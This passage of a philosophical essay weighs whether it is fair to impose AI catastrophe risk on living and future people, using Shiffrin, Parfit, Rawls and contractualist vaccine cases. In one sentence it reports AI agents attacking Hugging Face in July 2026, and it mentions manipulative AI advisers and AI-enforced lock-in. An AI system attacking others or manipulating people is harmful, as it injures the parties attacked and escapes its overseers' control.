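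That leaves nonalienation, which depends on what future people will care about most deeply. We can guess some of it, since most people probably won't want to die young or live in servitude. But a policy for the whole world can't follow everyone's commitments. Some people will welcome an economy run by machines, while a farmer in a community like the Amish may reject it as firmly as the religious patient refuses a blood transfusion.

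Gunderson suggests a more modest aim than guessing what later people will choose. We should make sure they can reflect on moral questions and act on their conclusions. For AI, this aim gives us a stronger reason to avoid lock-in, or dependence on manipulative AI advisers, than to avoid making later people somewhat poorer.

### Gold dropped from a plane

In a 1999 paper, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to give some of his wealth to the people of a nearby island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or contact them, so he flies over the island and drops gold cubes, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone, but one cube breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and admits that he is better off overall, but he isn't sure he would have accepted the risk if asked.

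Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged him. She contrasts the donor with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious person's arm to save him from a greater harm, such as drowning. We may presume consent to the rescue, but not to an injury whose only purpose is to give someone what she calls a pure benefit, a good that doesn't remove or prevent any harm. On her view, it would be wrong to break an unconscious stranger's arm to give him a better memory, even if he would value the memory more than an unbroken arm.

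If she is right, imposing a risk can wrong people who would gain from it on average, and even people who do gain. The gamble on AI could be worse than the gold case, because people who die in a catastrophe receive no compensation.

It matters whether AI would rescue people from harm or give them a pure benefit, by improving lives that were already good. Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery treats AI as a rescue. This is reasonable for people who have an incurable disease, live in severe poverty, or would otherwise die in a pandemic or a nuclear war. But for people who will be four times richer than we are even without AI, most of the extra wealth from AI would be a pure benefit.

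Longer life is harder to classify. If people in 2150 would live to 95 without AI and to 150 with it, we might think that AI prevents death at 95, or that it adds 55 years to an already long life. Shiffrin's distinction settles this only if we can say how long a person has to live before death stops being a serious harm. If nearly everyone already lived to 150, dying at 95 would probably seem tragically early.

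Presuming consent is easiest to justify when someone is in danger and can't answer. Rushing AI could save a patient who would otherwise die in 2045, but he is alive today and, like most living people, can speak for himself. Someone born in 2100 can't be asked, and AI's cures may save her if the alternative is never building AI. But rushing doesn't save her if a slower path would find the same cures before her birth, and most people born after 2100 are in no danger that only rushing can prevent.

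The exception is a danger that could strike before a slower path delivered better protection, such as an engineered pandemic in the 2050s. If faster AI were the best way to prevent it, the gamble would be partly an attempt to rescue future people. But anyone making this argument would have to show that AI reduces the total danger.

Shiffrin's argument also applies well beyond AI, since her main subject was procreation. Nobody is worse off for not being born, yet life brings pain and death, and nobody can ask a child for consent in advance. Singh (2012), in *Furthering the Case for Anti-natalism*, argues that her reasoning supports the view that having children is almost always wrong, though she seems unwilling to go that far. Anyone who thinks ordinary parents do nothing wrong should therefore treat her principle as a reason for caution, not as an absolute ban on risky benefits.

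One advantage of the principle for judging harm to the unborn is that a broken arm or a radiation disease can be a harm even if you would not have existed without the choice that led to it. In *Harming and Procreating*, Hanser considers an account of this kind. It can explain how the people who chose Parfit's risky energy policy harm those later exposed to radiation, but he asks whether it also implies that parents who conceive a disabled child harm that child. The account helps explain how people who survive in pain after an AI transition could be harmed, but it doesn't make early extinction a harm to people who never live.

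### Glad to be alive

If the transition succeeds, later people may say they are glad somebody took the risk. Some philosophers think this gladness could cancel a complaint about the risk.

Parfit suggests that a person born with a right that nobody could fulfil might say he was glad to be alive and waive it. He compares this to the right to privacy. If you ask someone to marry you and she accepts, she doesn't violate your right to privacy by moving in.

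A marriage proposal comes before the marriage, though, and people cannot waive a right before they exist. Some future people might also refuse to waive it. People can give up only their own complaints, not those of others who suffered or died.

The philosopher James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate someone's rights even if it leaves that person better off. If an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board, he will be glad he wasn't on it, but the airline still wronged him. Someone born after a reckless but successful AI transition could likewise be relieved at the result and angry at the people who took the risk.

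Being glad to exist doesn't mean approving of what led to your existence. If your grandparents met as refugees, you can be glad they met without being glad about the war. Parfit describes a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his life was well worth living. But the politician could reasonably think that girls should wait to have children and still not wish that this man had never been born.

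Enoch's example of the patients also shows that approving of something afterward differs from permitting it. He imagines the religious patient waking after the transfusion, perfectly happy that she received it. He still thinks treating her was more troubling than treating the man who was afraid of needles. If he is right, her later happiness doesn't remove the reason against treating her.

Survivors' gratitude is also weak evidence that the odds were good, because the worst outcomes may leave nobody to object. The table shows two gambles with made-up numbers. In both, later people are grateful after a success and object if their lives are wretched, and the same number of people live in every future where anyone survives.

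| | Safer gamble | More dangerous gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 90% | 50% |
| Early extinction | 9% | 45% |
| Survival in wretched lives | 1% | 5% |
| Share of surviving futures in which people are grateful | 99% | 91% |

Catastrophe is five times as likely in the second gamble, but among the futures that have people in them, the share in which those people are grateful is only slightly lower. If extinction were the only way to fail, all later people would be grateful after either gamble. Their survival might be some evidence that the danger had been small, as in the case of the marksmen who miss, but their gratitude would be no further evidence of that.

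Future people might approve of the gamble because its outcome shaped their preferences. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, describes consent as extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to limited options. People who grew up under a locked-in government, with AI teachers that praised its founders, might sincerely approve of the founders' gamble. Their approval would be more convincing if they could hear criticism and change their institutions.

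### Not knowing which generation you belong to

John Rawls's original position is a way to consider every generation without claiming that anyone has actually agreed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes the parties as trustees who choose principles for particular people. They want the best for those people but don't know facts about them that are morally irrelevant to the choice. Rawls thought the parties shouldn't know their generation either. To decide how much each generation should save for the next, they choose a rule they would want earlier generations to have followed.

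Parties choosing a policy on AI would know that they might be dying of cancer in 2031 or growing up in 2300. They could also choose to develop frontier AI later, so they would have no reason to compare developing it now only with never developing it.

The earlier comparison of launch dates gives a rough idea of what they would choose. Launching after 64 years instead of nine reduced the average living person's life expectancy by about 464 years, but raised humanity's chance of success from 68% to 92%. Suppose that each person born after a successful transition lives for 1,400 years, and that nobody is born after a failed one. The later launch then gives each of these people 0.24 × 1,400 = 336 more expected years. A party with an equal chance of being anyone should prefer the later launch if people born after the transition would outnumber those alive today by more than about 1.4 to one. That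 threshold is about 11 billion people, fewer than would be born in a century at today's rate.

The calculation counts never being born as a loss, but Rawls's parties already know that they belong to some generation and only wonder which one. So extinction matters to them mainly because they might be alive when it happens. Parfit objected that it is unfair to choose while assuming you will exist whatever you choose, much as it would be unfair to choose rules about women while certain you are a man. But if the parties might never exist, we have to imagine merely possible people making a choice, and Rawls had good reason to find that too strange.

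Future people's attitude to risk also matters. Rawls favoured choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad when nobody has reliable probabilities, gains above a decent minimum matter little, and the other options have intolerable worst outcomes. AI fits the first and third conditions fairly well. The second may hold for rich people in 2300, but not for a cancer patient today.

Even then, the rule may not favor any option. A permanent tyranny full of suffering is possible after a fast transition, a slow one or none at all. If the worst outcomes are equally bad, the rule gives no reason to prefer a 1% risk of them to a 10% risk. The economist John Harsanyi thought the parties should instead assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximize average well-being, in which case every percentage point of risk would matter to them.

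Dworkin doubts that such a choice can bind real people. A cautious rule may suit you when you don't know your position, but not once you know your talents and tastes. He distinguishes antecedent interest, which depends on what you know when you choose, from actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race, it may be in your antecedent interest to sell a ticket on an outsider for twice what you paid. That doesn't entitle anyone to take the ticket at that price when the horse is about to win.

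For AI, the original position is therefore most useful as a test of fairness. It would show whether a plan looks good only to people who know they are alive now.

### Asking people who are alive

Living people, unlike future people, could give or refuse consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that in medicine a single patient without expert knowledge can veto some treatments even against the will of many others. But the risk from AI can't be limited to people who accept it. If all but one in a million of the eight billion people alive agreed to the gamble, about 8,000 would still refuse.

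Häggström discusses an argument by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. If everyone has a veto, hardly any project that affects many people can go ahead. If some people have no veto, Hansson thinks it is wrong to speak of informed consent, because those people have no right to opt out. Häggström adds that universal vetoes would have halted much of the technological progress that made us rich.

Hansson has two further objections to treating the public like a patient. It is often unclear who is affected, and asking for consent emphasizes accepting a finished proposal, when people should also help develop the alternatives. A vote on whether to release an AI model would have the second problem if voters had no say over slower development, tighter limits or narrower tools.

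Häggström wants companies to go ahead only with democratic consent from well-informed voters, in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In his reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population. This is much weaker than requiring unanimity, but no institution could organize such a vote today, and many governments don't let their own citizens vote freely.

Surveys give only a rough idea of what people would say. In a poll of about 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the wording of questions can affect the answers. But the gap is so large that different wording alone would be unlikely to produce a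 majority for fast, unregulated development.

The Pew Research Center asked a broader question in 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 16% were more excited, and 42% were equally concerned and excited. The survey did not find a worldwide majority against AI, but this level of support falls far short of consent to a serious risk of extinction.

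Neither survey asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for a particular benefit, so they can't confirm Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk for a chance of living to 1,000. Both also took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

Even a fair vote of the whole world would settle the question only for people alive today. As the comparison of launch dates showed, voters who cared mainly about their own lives could knowingly approve a risk far too high for their descendants.

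A trustee could speak for later generations in debates about frontier AI. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner, who can make recommendations to public bodies but can't veto their decisions. A trustee for people in 2300 couldn't find out whether they would accept a gamble on AI, so the trustee would have to judge whether the benefits to them justified the risk.

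## Whether an expected benefit justifies the risk

A surgeon whose patient dies can tell the family that the patient would have agreed to the operation, or that it was the patient's best chance of living. The second claim can be true even if the patient would have refused. Similarly, people who want to build frontier AI quickly can argue, without appealing to consent, that the gamble gives each future person a better expected life than she would otherwise have.

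The argument fits Scanlon's contractualism, because it offers each person a justification. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. They would save one person from death rather than spare a million people a headache, because each of the million would suffer only a headache. But we rarely know in advance whom a choice will harm, so contractualists also need a way to weigh complaints about risk.

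### Three vaccines

In 2015 Johann Frick proposed ex ante contractualism, which weighs complaints by each person's prospects. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

- The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Whether it works for one child has no bearing on whether it works for another.
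- The selective vaccine saves 999,000 children unharmed, but doctors already know which 1,000 it can't help.

Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, life in full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and early death 0. The safe vaccine gives her 8 and the chancy one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the chancy vaccine. The same is true of every other child. Frick thinks we can therefore justify the chancy vaccine even to those who die, because it was the best choice for each of them when we made it. We can't justify the selective vaccine in this way to the 1,000 children it was never going to help. He ranks the chancy vaccine first and the selective one last, although about 1,000 children die with either.

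For future people, advanced AI could be like a risky vaccine, which might help or harm those who receive it. In the opening example, Frick's reasoning would justify taking the risk if the alternative were never building advanced AI, but it would favour waiting if we could build it later.

### The people who lose

Ex post contractualists judge a policy by the complaints people will have once the risk resolves. With the chancy vaccine, it is virtually certain that some child will die who could have lived with a paralysed leg. That child's complaint is stronger than any complaint about a leg, so ex post contractualists choose the safe vaccine. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) draws on Michael Otsuka's version of this view, in which a complaint is weaker the less likely it is that anyone will suffer the harm, whatever the chance for a particular person. Among a million children, the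 chance of at least one death is close to 100%, so the complaint keeps nearly all its strength.

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) supports the ex post side with a smaller case. Two children, Adam and Bill, are going blind, and a stranger, Teresa, can give them both one of two medicines. The first leaves each boy with considerably impaired sight, valued at 0.8, where full sight is 1. The second gives one boy full sight and leaves the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to be the one with full sight. The second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each boy, so beforehand it looks better for both.

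If Teresa knew which boy would do badly, she would choose the equal medicine, whether that boy was Adam or Bill, because she gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, without knowing which boy it is, since she would make the same choice either way.

Rüger thinks Frick's view also makes too much depend on ignorance. Suppose doctors had tested the children for the selective vaccine and then lost the results. Each child would again seem to have a 99.9% chance of surviving, and Frick would have to allow the vaccine, though the same 1,000 children would die. In a harsher example, a villain will either shoot one hostage dead or fire a shot that slightly disfigures 25 others with flying glass. If you know who is in which position, you should save the one under contractualism. If you don't know, letting the villain kill the one gives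 each of the 26 slightly better prospects, so on Frick's view you should let him.

Ex post contractualists have trouble justifying ordinary risks such as driving. Some people will certainly die on the roads next year, and their complaints will be much stronger than anyone's complaint about having to walk. Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that principles that rule out adding up harms work only in a handful of odd cases, and would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks.

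Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, finds a conflict between two things most of us believe. It seems fine to cure someone's headache at a tiny risk of killing her, and wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life. But if we take the tiny risk often enough, one person will probably die while many others are cured of their headaches.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow for a reply on Frick's behalf. Some philosophers think a bad result is less unfair to a child who had an equal chance of the good one. If they are right, Teresa might reasonably choose the gamble, depending on how much that fairness matters compared with the worse result.

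### When everyone wins or loses together

In these cases some people gain while others lose, which would not be true of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. The table compares the chancy vaccine with a gamble that gives each person the same odds but kills either all million people or none.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Value to each person beforehand | 9.99 | 9.99 |
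| What happens | About 1,000 people die | Nobody dies (99.9%) or everyone dies (0.1%) |
| What people would want if they knew their own fate | About 999,000 in favour, 1,000 against | All in favour or all against |
| Effect of halving the risk | About 500 fewer deaths | A 1-in-2,000 chance of saving a million people |

Sharing the risk removes the main ex post objection to the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say their argument does not apply when everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated, because Teresa can no longer work out what she would choose with full information. Oddly, the gamble that could kill a million people is easier to justify to each of them than the vaccine that kills about 1,000.

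A shared risk also makes it harder to argue for safety work on behalf of the people it would save. Halving separate risks prevents about 500 deaths. Halving a shared risk saves the same expected number of lives, but it will almost certainly make no difference to anyone.

People who doubt the odds have a better argument when the risk is shared. If the chancy vaccine killed 1% of children instead of the expected 0.1%, doctors would see about ten deaths among the first 1,000 instead of one, and they could stop. Nobody can run such a trial for a catastrophe that happens once and to everyone. The 0.1% would be only an estimate, and clear evidence that it was too low might come too late to use.

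Only extinction fits the right-hand column well. A successful transition could still make some people rich and leave others with nothing, and a permanent tyranny would benefit its rulers and harm its subjects. People who lost out in these futures could complain that others gained at their expense, so the ex post objection would apply again.

### Speaking for a generation

We have to identify a person before we can say that a gamble improves her prospects. *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) argues that those prospects can depend on how we identify her. In Rüger's case of the lost test results, Ann seems to have a 0.1% chance of dying if we identify her by name, but "the first child on the lost list" is certain to die, and that child may be Ann.

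*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to deal with this. We could call a policy better for everyone only if it comes out better under every way of picking people out, or we could require only one way that gives this result. The paper prefers the stricter test because the looser one amounts to a version of utilitarianism. On the stricter test, the selective vaccine isn't better for everyone than the safe one, even if doctors have lost the list.

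The problem is worse for people whose identities aren't fixed. "The first girl born in Lagos in 2100" could refer to someone on either the fast path or the slow one, so we can compare her prospects on the two, but "the girl whose parents met after AI closed their law firm" might refer to someone only on the fast path. A representative of future people would need descriptions of the first kind, which are much like Kumar's standpoints, and could then speak for whoever turned out to fit them.

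In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey suggest what such a representative might count. When a choice affects who will exist but not how many, they consider both how well people's lives turn out and how well each person could expect to do, given that she exists. The table applies the second measure to the safer and more dangerous gambles from the discussion of gratitude, counting a good life as 100 and a wretched one as −100.

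| | Safer gamble | More dangerous gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Success / extinction / wretched survival | 90% / 9% / 1% | 50% / 45% / 5% |
| Expected value of a life, given that she exists | 98 | 82 |
| Expected value if extinction counts as 0 | 89 | 45 |

Given that she exists, the more dangerous gamble leaves her 16 points worse off. If extinction counts as a loss, the difference is 44 points. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey don't discuss choices that change how many people exist, as extinction does. A representative could therefore insist on protection against servitude, misery and an unfair share of the gains, but would still need the premise that missing out on existence is a loss to object to extinction itself.

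### Tiny risks and a dying patient

Even if we grant that premise and treat future people's claims like anyone else's, Curran argues that their claims may be too weak to compete with those of the living. In one of her examples, a philanthropist called Arthur can pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die. He can instead fund AI safety research that halves the risk of an AI disaster in a country of 100 million people, from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

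Each patient faces almost certain death, while the research would spare each citizen a one-in-two-million chance of death. Frick's approach compares people one at a time, so it favours the patients. If the citizens' risks were independent, the ex post approach would favour the research, because Arthur could expect it to save about 50 people. But the disaster kills everyone or no one, and Arthur is almost certain that funding the research would save nobody. Curran concludes that the ex post approach also favours the patients.

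Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* makes the same point by asking what you could say to a desperately poor parent whose child may die because you moved money from malaria prevention to reducing existential risk.

Critics can answer that this reasoning would forbid sensible precautions. Curran raises this objection herself in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, using the example of a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing ten million people. A government can either remove the danger or save one sick man. Most of us think it should remove the danger, which saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but comparing the people one by one favours saving the sick man.

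She replies that a whole programme of disaster prevention will almost certainly save lives at some point, because engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings work and earthquakes keep happening. We don't have that confidence in a project aimed at the far future. She admits her reply has gaps, since a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone also seems worthwhile. She suspects that no moral theory can consistently prevent individuals from being outweighed by many trivial interests and still let us attend to catastrophic risks.

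Another objection is that we should ask whether the harms are comparable before allowing for how unlikely they are. Death in an AI disaster is as bad as death from disease, so the 100 million claims would count and could outweigh the ten. Curran answers with the example of a new flight path over an island where one person lives. It would save many travellers time, at a tiny risk that a plane falls on the resident. If we compared death with delay before considering the odds, we could never allow the flight path.

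Her argument depends on how much a choice reduces each person's risk. Arthur's donation reduces it by one in two million, but the delay in the opening example reduces it by six percentage points, 120,000 times as much. Curran decides whether a small claim counts at all against a large one by asking whether you could refuse to bear the smaller burden to save someone from the larger. You should cross a road to save a choking child despite a very small chance of being killed by a car. If the crossing carried a 6% chance of death, most people would think you could refuse. By this test, a person has a claim that counts if a delay would reduce their risk by six percentage points.

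A dying patient still has a stronger claim. Suppose he will die during the delay, but would have a 90% chance of living if AI arrived now, because that is the chance that the transition succeeds. His claim is 15 times as strong as that of someone who gains six percentage points of safety from the delay. Comparing claims strictly one by one favours him, however many other people there are. If smaller claims can be added together, 15 of them equal his. Even if AI would save all 600 million people who would die during a ten-year delay, six-point gains for nine billion people would balance their claims, counting every life equally. Nine billion is roughly everyone else now alive plus those born over the next dozen years.

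Frick himself doesn't always follow the strict comparison. He would rescue one trapped miner rather than reduce the risk of a fatal accident for 100 others from 3% to 1%. But with 1,000 others, rescuing the miner would mean about 20 more expected deaths, which Frick thinks is too many. In such cases, he would let concern for total well-being override contractualism. Rüger calls this ad hoc, but it seems hard to avoid when a policy affects the whole world.

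Curran's reasoning doesn't give future people a strong claim to faster progress either. She considers interventions that bring progress forward by, say, five years, and suggests that each future person would gain only slightly. Her argument is also about whom to help, so even if Arthur may leave a distant country exposed to a danger he didn't create, it doesn't follow that a company may create such a danger.

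### A fair system of risks

In 2003 Sven Ove Hansson proposed that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others, and that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. For example, two drivers endanger each other, but both gain from being allowed to drive.

The rule requires more than an expected benefit. Suppose a factory pollutes a village and pays each resident slightly more than enough to make up for the danger, while its owners keep nearly all the profit. The residents are better off overall, but they could reasonably call the arrangement unfair.

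People in 2300 can't endanger us, so we can't exchange risks with them as drivers do with one another. They could still belong to a chain in which each generation inherits benefits and dangers and passes some on. We inherited vaccines and nuclear warheads, and our descendants will live with the results of the risks we take. Such a chain could benefit nearly everyone if each generation took care not to gain mainly at the expense of the next.

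A gamble on AI could fail this test even if it raised average prospects. If a small group captured the gains, most later people would bear the risk for the benefit of that group's heirs. A hurried transition could also be unfair to later people if the extra risk mainly benefited people alive today. The two sides could still disagree about extinction, which would end the succession of generations but leave no later generation worse off than the one before.

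It is hard to decide how much belongs to the system being justified. A developer could say that technological progress as a whole has benefited us and that a rushed AI launch is part of it. Curran finds the same weakness in her own defence of disaster programmes, because someone could attach a useless project to a programme that saves lives and justify the two together. We can avoid this by asking what each risky practice adds to the system. By that test, leaded petrol is unjustified, even though the motor industry as a whole might be justified.

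### A safer way to the same benefit

This suggests a further condition, that a benefit justifies a risk only if there was no safer way to get it. Leaded petrol fails this test too, because other fuels were available.

In the opening example, building now carries ten points of risk, four of which would remain even after a delay. Later people have to accept those four to get advanced AI at all. Taking on the other six only brings AI sooner, so the value of AI to someone born in 2100 can't justify them if she would get the benefits anyway.

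Taken literally, the condition forbids far too much. Cars would be safer at walking pace, and nearly every activity has a slower or more expensive version that would hurt fewer people. The condition might also forbid AI forever, since another year of safety work could always bring some benefit. A better version would compare the extra risk with what the faster route adds, and allow the risk if the people who bear it gain enough in return. Later people would then have reason to wait only until they would lose more than they gained from another year of delay.

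Even in this version, the answer differs from person to person. A cure in 2040 comes too late for a patient who will die in 2035. He could accept the extra six points of risk for his own sake, but he would also be accepting them on everyone else's behalf. That might be justifiable if his claim is as strong as it appears when claims are compared one by one, but it is much harder to justify to someone who gains nothing from the extra risk.

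Because of the non-identity problem, the condition also has to apply to whoever lives in 2100. Someone who thinks an act is wrong only if it harms particular people will reject this.

Developers could also say that the safer route isn't available to them. If a careless rival would launch first at a 20% risk, a careful company that goes ahead at 10% may be taking the safest course it can. This is a fair defence for a company that has no influence over its rivals, but a poor one for companies that would each slow down if the others did, because together they could take the safer route. Each of those companies should at least have tried to reach an agreement with the others before using their haste to justify its own.
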